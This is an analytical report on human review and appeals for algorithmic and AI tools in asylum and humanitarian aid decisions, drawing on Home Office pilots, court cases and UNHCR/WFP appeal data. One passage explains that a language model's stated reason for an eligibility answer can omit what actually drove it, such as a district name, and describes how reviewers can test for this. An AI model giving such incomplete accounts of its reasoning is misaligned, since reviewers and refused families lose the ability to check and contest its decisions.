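| Dates in 2024 | May to June, September to October | October to December |
| Staff with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Staff without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

Technical specialists checked every interview summary before a decision-maker saw it, and removed 9 percent as inaccurate or incomplete. This was a sensible precaution, but it means the pilot did not test whether decision-makers would have noticed the problems themselves. The 23 minutes saved also do not account for the time specialists spent checking.

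The Home Office also reports that 23 percent of surveyed users, about six of 26 people, were not fully confident in the summaries they received. Only six people responded in the second phase, and the evaluators left out their answers. Staff reported their own data, and the Home Office chose offices that were available rather than representative.

Checks on a sample of decisions found similar quality with and without each tool. The evaluation does not give the size of that sample, and a small one could easily miss an occasional serious error. None of the staff interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence, because people may not notice when a summary influences them.

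A trial in Colorado shows why staff opinions are a poor substitute for measuring results. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, tested a tool that drafted follow-up questions for people claiming unemployment benefits. Eight adjudicators produced 788 drafts, using the tool every other week. All eight found it useful, but experienced reviewers who did not know which drafts had involved AI saw no clear difference in quality. The tool saved an average of four seconds, which could easily have been chance.

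According to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* page, the Home Office had not yet put the summary tool into operational use. In another written answer with the same title, the minister Alex Norris (2026) stressed that staff cannot use the tool to decide a claim. A summary could still influence the decision staff make.

Suppose a father tells an aid worker that his brother used to send money every month but stopped in May. A language model summarises this as "receives support from a brother abroad". The caseworker reads the summary, searches the transcript for the brother and finds the passage about monthly payments. She takes this as confirmation, stops reading just before the sentence about May and refuses the family. She made the decision herself and checked the source, but she missed the error because she relied on the summary to decide what to look for.

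The pilot's summaries had no references to the transcript because the designers wanted to keep the tool simple. References would make false statements easier to check, but they would not reveal facts that the summary omits. To find an omission, the caseworker has to read the whole transcript, and much of the time saved presumably comes from reading it less closely. According to a legal opinion reported by EIN, a British immigration law service, there is "a significant risk" that officials who rely on summaries instead of the full evidence will overlook something relevant.

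An average error rate can also hide higher error rates for some groups. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) raises this concern about nationality and language. A 9 percent rate could mean that 5 percent of summaries were faulty for nine-tenths of applicants and 45 percent for the rest. The Home Office did not publish a breakdown by group. In June, Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) called for an independent investigation, remedies for affected applicants and thorough guidance for caseworkers before any future version of the tools.

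### Ben Green's objection

Green, then a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring human oversight can make a bad tool more acceptable without making it safer. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Most of the research he reviews suggests that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants, and tended to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

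Even if reviewers cannot correct a tool's mistakes, the promise of review reassures the public and lets an agency adopt a tool it might otherwise have rejected. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame the reviewer. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The review requirement protected the people who had chosen the technology, as Elish's crumple zones do.

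One reply to Green is that agencies can design oversight better and test whether it works. The child protection trial, which appeared after his article, supports this. It shows that his pessimism does not apply to every setting, but it does not show that an ordinary approval screen works. Green also accepts that better design could improve oversight. He wants agencies to test how people use an algorithm before adopting it, first with members of the public and then with practitioners, and to publish their justification and submit it for outside approval. He and the defenders of oversight therefore agree that an agency should have evidence before it relies on reviewers.

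They disagree more about tools with bad rules. Green argues that if an algorithm ignores something important, the agency should change it or stop using it, rather than expect staff to keep overriding it. This is the better long-term solution, but Household B needs food before the next version of the formula is ready. Caseworkers can override the score in the meantime, as long as the agency does not treat their overrides as a reason to keep the formula.

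### Conditions for effective review

In *Rethinking the Loop*, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) recommend giving reviewers of public benefits decisions enough time, training and information, and the power to overturn results. They acknowledge that research does not establish which forms of oversight work best for benefits. Some proposed conditions have more support than others.

There is some evidence that having more time helps. In the Colorado trial, adjudicators who worked without AI and without a backlog wrote better follow-up questions than staff had originally sent in the same kinds of cases. Reviewers preferred the trial drafts in 56 percent of comparisons and the original ones in 26 percent. But Magesh and colleagues point out that the participants may have been unusually skilled, or may have taken more care because they were in a trial. A minimum time per case would at least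 prevent three-second approvals, but a reviewer could still miss a mistake if the crucial fact isn't on the screen.

Access to source documents is therefore at least as important. A reviewer of Household A's case needs the registration interview and a way to contact the family, because the score and the record contain the same mistake. Gosciak and colleagues suggest that chatbots quote the relevant policy so that caseworkers can check it, but they are still testing whether this improves accuracy.

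Another proposal is to make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the score. Green cites studies in which this improved decisions, but it does not remove automation bias. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people answered questions alone and then consulted a language model. Their accuracy rose from 55 to 71 percent, but the model alone scored 75 percent. They moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong. The average shift would have taken an undecided person to about 69 percent confidence in a wrong answer and 82 percent in a right one.

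Judging first also takes longer, because the reviewer has to work through the case without the tool's help. An agency could have reviewers do this for a random sample of cases. It would then have a record of how often the tool changed reviewers' minds, and could check whether those changes improved the decisions.

Staff also need to be able to override a result without punishment, or agreeing with the tool becomes the safer choice. The Allegheny staff sometimes overrode scores even though they needed approval, so requiring approval does not always prevent overrides. But the American judges had plenty of freedom to override and often used it badly. Managers should not set a target for overrides either, because a caseworker who has to disagree with 5 percent of results will do so even if fewer are wrong.

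Override records are useful only if someone checks whether the overrides were right. In the invented example, 180 of the reviewers' 480 overrides are mistakes, but a manager who saw only the total might take it as a sign of careful work. The records also do not show the 700 errors that reviewers accepted. To estimate how often reviewers make each kind of mistake, the agency needs independent staff to re-examine random samples of overrides and agreements, preferably by contacting the families.

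Planted test cases measure the same rates more directly. The agency adds files with known correct results to the normal workload and gives some of them a deliberately wrong score. The Los Angeles experiment worked in much the same way, with experts establishing the right answers beforehand. If reviewers catch 15 of 50 planted errors, the estimated correction rate is 30 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 17 to 43 percent. The agency also has to plant correct results to find out how often reviewers wrongly overturn them. If reviewers wrongly overturn 2 percent, 50 such files would produce only one mistake on average, so the agency would need several hundred. The files should be invented or come from closed cases, so that no family misses a distribution because of a test.

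## What must an eligibility tool provide for an appeal to be possible?

An appeal can work only if the family knows what the agency recorded about them, a reviewer can reproduce the result, and someone has the power to change it. The agency must store the information needed for an appeal on the day it makes the decision, because staff may later update the family's record or the formula.

### From refusal to a new decision

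Each step of an appeal requires something from the tool or the records around it.

| Step | What the system must store or produce |
|---|---|
| The family learns of the decision | A notice with the programme, date and result, the fact that staff used a tool, and how to appeal |
| The family sees the reasons and data | Every input value, with its source and date, plus the score and cut-off |
| The family corrects the data | The new value and the evidence for it, alongside the old value |
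| A reviewer judges the case afresh | The inputs, the version of the formula or model, and the cut-off as they stood that day, with any override and the reason for it |
| Someone changes the result | The decision owner, the reviewer, the new result, and an update that reaches the distribution list |

Families often lack even the information in the first row. *Transparency and Accountability from the Bottom-Up* (Rodgers and Saghir, 2025) draws on three studies of people's experiences with cash aid in Lebanon. Interviewees often identified a programme only by its funder or the colour of its card, so the researchers could not always tell which programme they meant. A family that knows only these details may not know where to send an appeal.

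A family also needs to know that staff used a tool, or it may waste its appeal arguing that a clerk disliked the family. The Dutch government's SyRI system combined up to 17 databases to score people in poor neighbourhoods for fraud risk. *Social Protection Rights in the Age of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Frota, 2026) reports that the government didn't tell people they were being scored or give them a way to contest the scores. A Dutch court ruled against the system in 2020.

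The reasons given for a decision must be specific enough to check. Frota reports that Serbia's Social Card, a state welfare registry, excluded an estimated 22,000 to 27,000 people, often because of outdated or misclassified data. The registry listed cars people had long since sold for scrap, and in one case counted a donation for a funeral as income. A family told only that its income was too high would be unlikely to think of the funeral donation, so it would need to see the amount, date and source of the income counted.

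The system should also store a blank as a blank. If the software converts Household A's empty disability box to "no", a reviewer will think the clerk asked about disability and the family said there was none.

Corrections can get stuck between databases. WFP usually records complaints in SugarCRM, which is separate from UNHCR's proGres. UNHCR and WFP's *Technical Brief on UNHCR-WFP Joint Appeals Processes for Targeted Assistance* (2024) describes a direct link between the agencies' systems as still in development, so staff have to transfer appeals between them until it is ready. Different people also handle different corrections. A family normally reports a birth at a registration site, but a protection caseworker updates disability information. If Household A had a new baby and an unrecorded disability, it might have to pursue both corrections separately to get the decision changed.

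The reviewer needs the old version of the rule as well as the current one. Suppose the programme refused Household A in March, when the cut-off was 6, and raised the cut-off to 9 in June. If the reviewer corrects the household's record in June and runs the current version, the household scores 8, below the new cut-off, and the tool refuses it again. Running the March version shows that the household should have received three months of aid. If the tool uses a learned model, the agency has to keep a working copy from before each retraining.

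Sometimes the agency cannot reproduce a refusal because it did not keep these records. It would be unfair to make the family prove that the missing calculation was wrong. The Council of Europe's *Transparency and Accountability* notes that European human rights bodies have shifted the burden of proof to the authorities when only the authorities know the relevant facts. An aid agency could do the same in appeals and accept the family's account unless staff can disprove it.

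### The appeals of households A and B

Household A's notice could list its points for each trait, its total of 5 and the cut-off of 6. The family sees that its disabled member earned no points and tells the agency. A caseworker visits, confirms the disability and records it. The score rises to 8, which reverses the refusal. The reviewer doesn't have to make an exception, because the household met the criteria all along.

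Household B's notice would show 2 points for a child under five and −4 for two adults able to work. Those facts and the total of −2 are correct. The family can bring proof of its debt, but the form has no box for it, so running the tool again produces another refusal. Only a reviewer with the power to override the score can help. She also needs information the tool never collected, such as how much the family owes and what it has eaten this week. The system therefore has to let her record facts that are not in the formula and her reason for overriding the score.

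Correcting data fixes implementation exclusion errors but not design exclusion errors. If appeals can only correct data, an agency can handle them promptly and accurately and still turn away every family like B.

UNHCR and WFP suggest that staff could visit households that the criteria miss and reassess them with a short questionnaire covering more than the original indicators. As of their November 2024 brief, the agencies' joint targeting hub knew of no joint appeals process that had done this. The agencies advise against inviting families to request a visit, because too many might do so. They recommend instead that field staff and community representatives refer families and that a different team reassess them.

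This would limit the work, but Household B could not start the only kind of appeal likely to help it. Someone would have to notice the family first. UNHCR and WFP acknowledge that field staff can miss vulnerable households and that community representatives may ignore marginalised ones. As a compromise, any family could request a reassessment, and staff would visit those with the strongest evidence of need. Staff would still have to read all the requests, but a family would not need to know the right person.

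The agency could also use appeals to find new criteria. In Lebanon, UNHCR and WFP set up a mechanism to do this by analysing appellants' data for kinds of hardship that the criteria had missed. If debt kept appearing, the agencies could add it to the criteria, which would help every family like B. But they had made little use of survey data or community feedback for this purpose. The mechanism also used appellants' registration data without checking that they were up to date, so it could have repeated the error in a record like A's.

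Software could widen the difference between the two appeals. UNHCR and WFP suggest that when there are too many appeals, staff might start with those most likely to succeed, based on the criteria a family would meet if its claims were true. Household A would score 8 and go near the front, while Household B would still score −2 and go to the back, however hungry it was. The agencies planned a project from January 2024 to June 2025 to develop software that would sort appeals automatically. If the software follows the same rule, it will favour appeals that correct a record over those that challenge the criteria.

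### What different explanations let people contest

Agencies can explain a score in several ways, and not every true explanation is useful to the family that receives it.

| Explanation | What Household A learns | What Household B learns |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Disability counts, so it should check its record | Debt does not count |
| Points breakdown | The agency gave it no points for disability | Its two working-age adults cost it 4 points, and the sum is right |
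| Counterfactual | It would have qualified with a recorded disability | It would have qualified with four more children under five |

Published criteria are the only explanation in the table that people can use before a decision. In Rwanda and Niger, UNHCR and WFP consulted communities on a draft list of criteria, so people could object to an omission while staff could still change the list. Publication also lets families check their own eligibility. Frota gives the example of Portugal's online benefit calculators, which use the same legal formula as the government to show people what they are entitled to before they apply.

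A points breakdown lets a family contest the facts and the arithmetic, but it does not justify the weights. Idaho used a tool of this kind to set budgets for disabled people's home care. Winmill describes one woman's calculation in *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong*. The software started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation. She could check that her age was correct, but the breakdown did not show why it reduced her budget by $3,190.68. To contest that deduction, she would need to know how the state had derived it and how often the tool set budgets too low.

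A learned model may not assign a fixed number of points to each trait. Feature attributions are meant to provide something similar. They divide the difference between a household's result and a baseline, such as the average result, among the household's traits. A family might learn that its district lowered its predicted poverty by 8 percentage points and its phone use lowered it by 5. The family could then ask whether the agency had the right phone number, or object to the use of districts at all.

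Attributions can mislead people about what would change the result. Suppose a model adds 6 points to a household's score only when it has both a single head and a disabled member. A common method, based on Shapley values from game theory, adds the traits in every possible order and averages the effect of each. With a household that has neither trait as the baseline, the method assigns 3 points to each trait, although removing either would lower the score by 6. If nobody has recorded the disability, it assigns zero to both, although recording the disability would add 6. An attribution is based on the record the model received, so it can be a poor guide to what is missing from that record.

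Counterfactuals are better for finding missing facts, because they show a family what would have changed the result. Household A would also have qualified with a third child under five, or if its one working-age adult had been unable to work. The agency can ask the family whether either of these is true but missing from the record. The agency can also produce counterfactuals for a learned model by changing one input and running the model again. Whoever holds the model can read its weights and test it, so Frota goes too far in writing that a learned model's inference parameters "cannot technically be observed at all". However, the holder may be unable to turn the weights into a reason that a family can argue with.

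Household B's counterfactual is true but absurd. Telling a family that it would qualify with one fewer working adult would also be dangerous, because the family might send someone away or pretend to have done so. An agency should choose counterfactuals that point to possible errors in the record, and tell B plainly that debt does not count.

A language model's explanation needs more caution, because the reason it gives may not be what caused its answer. Suppose a caseworker pastes interview notes into a chatbot and asks whether the family qualifies and why. The chatbot answers no and cites the two adults able to work. It produced both the answer and the reason by generating likely text, and the name of the family's district might have changed the answer without appearing in the explanation. Asking the model to reason in writing first does not solve this, because that reasoning can also omit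 something that influenced the answer.

A reviewer can test for this by running the same notes many times, changing only the district. If the answers change but the stated reasons never include the district, the reasons are incomplete. She can still check whether two adults are able to work and whether that justifies a refusal under the rules. But she should treat the explanation as an argument to check, not a record of how the model reached its answer. For a points score, the notice should take its figures directly from the stored calculation. A language model could translate or simplify the notice, but someone would need to check that it had not changed the reasons.

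### Home care in Arkansas and Idaho

American courts have dealt with these problems in state programmes that pay for disabled people's care at home. Their rulings do not bind aid agencies, but they show in unusual detail what happens when people try to appeal against a score that nobody has explained.

Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, received 56 hours of paid care a week in Arkansas, based on a nurse's assessment. The state then replaced the nurses' discretion with an algorithm that cut his care to 32 hours, although his condition had not changed. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations*, by Brown, Richardson and colleagues, examines his case among others.

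In 2016 a federal court in Arkansas ordered the state to explain such cuts in its notices as specifically as was reasonably practicable. Each notice had to refer, where applicable, to the person's assessment, the group the system had put them in, and the algorithm. The court did not require a general explanation of how the algorithm worked, and found it sufficient that the state had disclosed the algorithm during the lawsuit. Such a notice would help someone whose assessment contained a mistake, but it would be much less useful to someone who thought the grouping itself was wrong.

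Ledgerwood's own case challenged how the state had adopted the algorithm. State courts blocked its use because the state had not mentioned it when consulting the public on the rule. Four days after one injunction, the state issued an emergency rule to keep using the tool. A court blocked that rule too and penalised the state for contempt. The state later followed the proper procedure and introduced an amended version, but under public pressure the legislature made it abandon the system. According to Brown and colleagues, the replacement relies less on algorithms but still has problems.

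In July 2011, Idaho changed the weights, variables and starting amount in its budget tool, according to a summary by the legal research site Midpage. Many people's budgets fell, but their notices gave only the new amount. The state called the reasons "trade secrets", according to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a page by the ACLU of Idaho, which represented those affected.

The federal court stopped the cuts and rejected two versions of the state's proposed notice. The notice came with copies of the calculation and the assessment, but these did not explain why a budget had fallen. To find out, a person needed to compare the old calculation with the new one and see whether the change came from the assessment or the formula, which is another reason to keep old versions.

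The tool was also unreliable. The state started with records for 3,512 people, but so many contained errors or gaps that it built the tool from only 733. State staff estimated that the tool would set inadequate budgets for 10 to 15 percent of participants. The state had also eliminated an earlier process in which staff reconsidered budgets and increased 62 percent of them.

The remaining appeals process could not make up for this. A manager could raise a budget only for the person's "health and safety", which the state had never defined, and people whose requests were denied got no reasons. At a hearing, the officer could send the case back but could not change the budget. Many participants needed help to read the notice, and a hearing typically took two to four hours, plus many more hours of preparation.

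In March 2016, the judge, B. Lynn Winmill, ruled that the tool was so unreliable that it deprived people of benefits arbitrarily. He ordered the state to:

- define "health and safety" in writing and list the documents people needed to prove it;
- give reasons when it rejected a request for a higher budget;
- find a competent person who would commit to helping each participant before it confirmed a cut;
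- let participants see the relevant parts of the assessment booklet and use them at a hearing.

The booklet mattered because assessors copied scores from it by hand, and an error of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Until then, participants could look at some of its questions but could not use it as evidence at a hearing.

Courts have disagreed about whether a notice must mention the tool. The Arkansas court required it, but the Idaho court required only the reasons for a cut, including the assessor's scores and observations. A West Virginia court also approved a notice that explained the budget without mentioning the tool. A notice that doesn't mention the tool might be enough for someone to find a mistake in an assessment, but people would not learn from it that they all had the same problem with a formula.

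Idaho agreed in a settlement to replace its tool, then chose one whose publisher would not let participants see the manual. In 2023, another judge held that withholding the manual throughout an appeal "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process", as the ACLU of Idaho reported. The publisher stopped working with the state, which had to look for another tool. In March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho held the state in contempt because it still had not replaced the original tool (*Memorandum Decision & Order*, 2025). It would have been much easier to settle access to the manual before choosing the tool.

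### Openness and gaming

People who know how a test works may change their answers to suit it. The Idaho publisher gave this reason for secrecy, and aid agencies have it too. UNHCR and WFP published their full criteria in Rwanda and Niger but gave only summaries in Uganda and Mauritania, citing both fraud and complexity.

Complexity is the weaker reason for withholding the method. A family can see that its record omits a member's disability without understanding every criterion in an index. If staff cannot explain the method even in outline, the agency should consider a simpler one. UNHCR and WFP argue that a short, public list of criteria can build trust and reduce appeals by letting people check whether they qualify. A smaller share of the households eligible to appeal did so in Rwanda than in Uganda or Mauritania, but the programmes differed in too many ways to attribute this to openness.

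The risk of fraud depends on how well staff can check what people tell them. Suppose publishing a formula leads 200 families to report a real disability that was missing from their records and 300 to invent one. If checks catch 90 percent of the false claims, 30 succeed, but if they catch only 20 percent, 240 succeed, which is more than the 200 genuine corrections. Staff can usually confirm how many children live in a household, but a debt to a relative is much harder to verify. UNHCR and WFP give no fraud figures for any of the four operations, so we can't tell from them whether secrecy prevented any fraud.

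An agency can show each family its own data and a summary of the criteria without revealing the weights. That would be enough for Household A, which needs to know that disability counts and that its record has none, but not that a disability is worth 3 points. Household B has more use for the full formula, because its complaint is about what the formula leaves out, though a complete list of criteria without weights would show that too.

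The Idaho judges also looked for a compromise. Winmill suggested giving people access to only the scoring pages and worksheets they needed, under an order protecting the publisher's material. *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (Idaho Business Review, 2023) reports that the 2023 ruling offered an alternative if the parties could not agree on disclosure, which was to have independent, trained assessors who could read the manual and help participants. An aid agency could similarly let an independent adviser see the full formula and check a family's score. The family would have to trust the adviser, but someone outside the agency would be checking its work.

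Secrecy also does harm, and the best evidence comes from Lebanon, where agencies have used an undisclosed proxy means test to choose who gets cash. *The hidden costs of opaque targeting* (de Soye and Saghir, 2026) describes a study that was meant to examine false rumours on social media, but the researchers concluded that the formula's opacity was the main driver of misinformation about cash aid. In 12 focus groups with 150 people, both Lebanese and Syrian participants described selection as inconsistent or a matter of luck. Some of these critics were receiving aid themselves, so disappointment at being refused cannot explain all the complaints.

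When people lack official information, they look for it elsewhere. Kilani, in *Racing against rumours*, found that people in Lebanon turned to WhatsApp groups, religious leaders and former aid workers because official channels seemed slow or out of reach. They made decisions about registration and aid based on unverified information. Secrecy about eligibility may therefore give an advantage to families who know a former aid worker, without preventing gaming.

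These studies are better evidence that people distrust a secret formula than that publishing it would restore their trust. None compared a secret formula with a published one, and de Soye and Saghir favour universal benefits over selection. They also cite a 2022 evaluation that found about 90 percent of refugee households in Lebanon counted as severely vulnerable, so the test did not distinguish well between them. If an agency published such a formula, a refused family might learn that it lost aid because its score differed slightly from an equally poor neighbour's. The family would understand the decision better but have little reason to think it fair.

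## What happens when people appeal decisions about aid?

In the two refugee operations with published success rates, most families who appealed moved to a higher level of aid. UNHCR and WFP had planned an appeals process in both. But evaluators found that people in most WFP operations had no adequate way to appeal. Aid decisions in the two refugee operations were based on lists of criteria and weighted indexes, so the results are only indirect evidence about appeals against AI.

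### From the help desk to the distribution list

UNHCR and WFP sort refugee households into categories by vulnerability. Families in the top category get the most aid, those in the middle may get less, and those whom the agencies consider self-reliant may get none. An appeal is a request to move up, so a family can appeal against a half ration as well as a refusal. Household A, whose record omits a disability, would go through roughly these steps:

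1. The family tells a help desk, helpline or caseworker that its record is wrong, and staff enter the appeal in a database.
2. Data staff remove duplicates and refer the case to a protection caseworker.
3. The caseworker visits if necessary, confirms the disability and updates the record.
4. Staff apply the criteria to the new record and propose a higher category.
5. UNHCR and WFP both approve the change.
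6. The agencies tell the family the result and include it in the next distribution at the higher level.

A joint committee can handle the fifth step. Its members should see how many appeals are succeeding and what that will cost, so they consider the budget again after the family has proved its case. Both agencies have to approve a move to a higher category, but the brief doesn't require both to approve the rejection of an appeal. The spot checks it recommends might still catch wrong rejections. Under the brief, offices should also write down roles and responsibilities, but they don't have to name an owner for each appeal.

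UNHCR and WFP advise staff to answer appeals before changing anyone's aid, as far as possible. UNHCR's *Communication, feedback and appeals* (2024), a set of training slides, lists setting up appeals as step 7 of the targeting process, before carrying out the selection in step 8. Families should hear about changes three to six months ahead. Staff should ideally reply to appeals within one month, and within two at most. If they can't answer everyone before the changes, UNHCR and WFP suggest considering a delay for families still waiting.

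In Niger and Mauritania, staff answered the first appeals before aid changed. Uganda and Rwanda opened appeals at the same time as the first distributions under the new system, so a wrongly classified family could lose aid before anyone looked at its case. If distributions were monthly and a reply took two months, the family might miss two distributions. Mauritania stopped accepting appeals after three weeks, so a family whose main earner had an accident in the fourth week was too late to appeal. The other three countries accepted appeals continuously.

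Under the brief, families can appeal again only if their circumstances have changed, so if staff wrongly reject Household A's first appeal, the household cannot appeal again on the same facts.

### Results in Rwanda, Mauritania and Uganda

The percentages that UNHCR and WFP published are shares of the households that the agencies did not at first class as most vulnerable, not of all refugees or all households refused aid.

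| | Rwanda, 2021 | Mauritania, 2022 | Uganda, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period counted | First six months | Three-week window | First four months |
| Appeals | 1,926 | 3,435 | 27,039 |
| Share of the base that appealed | 16% | 41% | 23% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 71% | 60% | Not published |
| Share of the base that moved up | 11% | 25% | Not published |

These figures imply a base of about 12,000 households in Rwanda, 8,400 in Mauritania and 118,000 in Uganda. There are no figures for Niger, where the agencies expected few appeals because community committees had helped sort the households.

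If staff correctly decided the appeals made during Mauritania's three-week window, at least a quarter of the households below the top category were in the wrong one by the time they appealed. But staff made only a limited number of home visits, so some of the successful appeals probably relied on information that nobody had checked in person. Some families who won their appeals still did not receive full aid, because they moved only from the lowest category to the middle one.

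In Rwanda, staff mistakenly left some vulnerable households off the first distribution lists. The agencies think these mistakes led to a limited number of the appeals. Such appeals were probably easy to win and may have raised the success rate, but they aren't evidence of how good or bad the criteria were.

UNHCR and WFP expect more appeals when there is too little money for everyone in need, when the gap in aid between categories is large, or when families have only one chance to appeal. Mauritania's high appeal rate fits this pattern, because the operation there was prioritizing aid under a shortage and allowed appeals only during a single short period. Rwanda had published its criteria and kept its appeal period open. Three operations are too few to separate the effects of these factors, though.

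The agencies suggest planning for appeals from about 15 to 40 percent of the base. In WFP's experiment in Lebanon, about half of the households that lost their food parcels appealed, so an office that treats 40 percent as the worst case could be short of staff.

### The families who never appeal

People who appeal probably have stronger cases on average than people who don't, so the 71 percent success rate of appeals in Rwanda can't be applied to the roughly 10,100 households, 84 percent of the base, that never appealed. If 5 percent of those households had a similar mistake in their records, about 500 more families were in the wrong category; at 20 percent, the number would be about 2,000, more than the roughly 1,370 moved up on appeal. An agency could estimate the actual share by visiting a random sample of households that had not appealed.

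Some families don't appeal because they agree with the decision, and others because they cannot get through. Rodgers and Saghir describe the obstacles in several aid and state programmes in Lebanon. People received text messages that rejected them without giving a reason, and they called hotlines that nobody answered. One man complained that he lost his phone credit because he pressed the wrong key on the automated menu. The interviews don't measure how common these problems are.

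One Lebanese woman had separated from her husband, but his name and number were still on the family's file. Any message about the aid went to him, and he told their children that he had received none. A woman in her position could miss the appeal period because the agency had sent the decision to her husband. She would have to update the file to fix this, which Rodgers and Saghir found could take a long time when staff did not respond.

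Past rejections also discouraged people from trying again. Some felt that assessments forced them to beg. Three Syrians had not applied for Lebanon's disability allowance because someone had wrongly told them that their nationality excluded them. They had no decision to appeal, so even a perfect appeals process would not have helped them.

UNHCR and WFP report that people in Uganda, Rwanda, Niger and Mauritania submitted appeals at help desks and other face-to-face channels much more often than by phone. An agency that replaced its desks with a helpline or an app to save money would remove the channel people used most. A different channel may work better for replies, however. In Uganda, a phone call was the most popular way to receive one. In Rwanda, people had to go back to the appeal desk and ask, which the agencies list as something to improve.

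Mobile teams can reach people who cannot walk to a help desk. Mauritania sent such teams to the villages around its refugee camp. The agencies also recommend breaking down appeals by location, sex, age and ability, which could show where people are having trouble. If 25 percent of eligible households appeal in one settlement and 5 percent in another, the second may have better records, or it may have no help desk within walking distance.

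### Fifty caseworkers and 27,039 appeals

Most appeals arrive soon after families learn their category. In Rwanda, appeals peaked twice in the first two months, with a sharp rise after the first distributions. An agency needs temporary staff for this period, sometimes many, as in Uganda.

UNHCR and WFP recruited about 50 extra staff there. They assumed that a caseworker could process four or five appeals a day as long as the households were easy to find. Taking the midpoint, the time needed for all the appeals is

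27,039 ÷ (50 × 4.5) ≈ 120 working days

or 24 weeks. At five appeals a day it would be 108 days, and at four it would be 135. The agencies' two-month limit allows about 40 working days. To process every appeal within 40 days, they would have needed about 150 caseworkers.

This rough estimate could be too low or too high. It assumes that all 50 people spent their whole day on cases, but they also received appeals and managed data. If those tasks took half their time, the work would last 240 days. The work could also go faster, because the estimate leaves out regular caseworkers, and registration staff could deal with births and marriages. If a third of the appeals needed no caseworker, the work would take 80 days.

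The appeals arrived over four months, but the calculation also assumes that they were all waiting on the first morning. If they had arrived steadily, at about 338 a day, the staff could have processed 225 a day. By the end of the fourth month, about 9,000 families would still have been waiting, and their appeals would have taken another 40 working days to process. The last of them would have reached a caseworker just as the two months ran out, with the approval and the reply still to come. An early peak would have made the wait longer. If two-thirds of the appeals had come in the first month, the queue at the end of that month would have taken 60 working days to clear.

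The agencies do not report how long Ugandan families waited, but they do report "major challenges", which they attribute to unpredictable funding for caseworkers and the late recruitment of someone to manage the appeals data. Without that person, nobody was well placed to clean the data and refer cases, so caseworkers may have been short of files while families waited. Rwanda recruited 12 temporary staff, or one for every 160 appeals, compared with one for every 540 in Uganda. But the jobs differed, because Rwanda's temporary staff mainly took in appeals and coordinated the regular caseworkers.

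Agencies can improve appeals inexpensively by spreading the work out. When appeals take place before aid changes, UNHCR and WFP suggest inviting one zone of a settlement to appeal at a time. This doesn't reduce the number of caseworker days, but it lets a small team finish one zone before the next one starts, if the agency begins early enough.

### Sorting the queue by software

UNHCR and WFP planned to develop the sorting software by June 2025 for times when there are more appeals than staff can handle. UNHCR's Data Innovation Fund supported the project, but the agencies do not appear to have published its results. They don't describe the software as AI, and it doesn't have to be, because a short program could add each family's claims to its record and recalculate the family's category.

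Sorting appeals changes the order in which staff decide them, but not how many they can decide in a day. Suppose all 27,039 Ugandan appeals were waiting at once, a team of 50 caseworkers processed 225 a day, and 60 percent of the appeals deserved to succeed, as in Mauritania. In random order, families would wait 60 working days on average, whether or not they had a good case. If software put all the good cases first, staff would finish them in 72 days, and those families would wait 36 days on average. Families with weaker cases would wait 96 days on average.

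That helps families who are going without food by mistake. But sorting this way works only if the software can recognise a good case from what a clerk typed at the help desk. If the clerk left out the disability in Household A again, the appeal would go to the back of the queue for the same reason the family lost its aid.

An agency could limit the harm by setting a deadline for a person to look at each appeal, whatever its rank. It could also have staff decide a random sample of low-ranked appeals early. If many of those succeeded, the ranking would need fixing.

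UNHCR has a related tool, CareLine, that helps staff handle refugees' inquiries. According to UNHCR, it identifies possible duplicates, sorts requests by type and supports triage, with human oversight. It also confirms that a message has arrived, which would help with the silence that people complained of in Lebanon, although they would still have to wait for a decision. CareLine handles inquiries in general, so it doesn't show how well software can rank appeals.

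### Appeals against the criteria

A family like Household B had little to gain from any of the four processes. In every country, UNHCR and WFP list the follow-up of vulnerable households outside the criteria as an area for improvement. The 71 and 60 percent success rates mainly measure how often families could show that their records were wrong, and are not evidence that appeals work for people the criteria overlook.

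A low appeal rate doesn't show that the criteria are good. Where the criteria are public, as in Rwanda, a hungry family that sees it doesn't meet them may conclude there is no reason to appeal. The agency then never hears from the people who could have told it what the criteria missed. Publishing the criteria is still worthwhile, but the agency needs another way to hear from these families, such as regular community meetings.

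In Lebanon, UNHCR and WFP's Grievance Redress Mechanism was supposed to deal with this problem by using appeals to find new criteria. A family wins its appeal if it belongs to a type of household that staff have added to the criteria. But staff would not have known about Household B's debt unless somebody had asked about it in a survey or a community meeting, and the mechanism seldom used either.

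The scope narrows further when money is short. In a prioritization exercise, the agencies advise focusing on households that are *highly* vulnerable but don't meet the criteria. Household B would then have to show that it was worse off than many other families in need.

### The appeals resource buffer

A family can win its appeal and still get no food if the agency has promised all its aid to other households. UNHCR and WFP therefore recommend an appeals resource buffer, which is money or aid set aside for people whose appeals succeed.

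The buffer can take up a large part of the programme. In the invented district of 10,000 households, an agency that fills all 4,000 of its places at once refuses 6,000. At Rwanda's rates, about 680 of those would appeal successfully, and at Mauritania's about 1,480. Holding places back for them also means refusing more households at the start, some of whom will appeal and win. If R is the number of places in reserve and q is the share of refused households that win an appeal, the agency needs

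R = q(6,000 + R)

which gives R = 6,000q ÷ (1 − q). With Rwanda's q of about 0.114, the agency should keep about 770 places. With Mauritania's 0.246, it should keep about 1,960, almost half of all it has. Real buffers could be smaller, because some winners move only to a middle category and need less than a full place.

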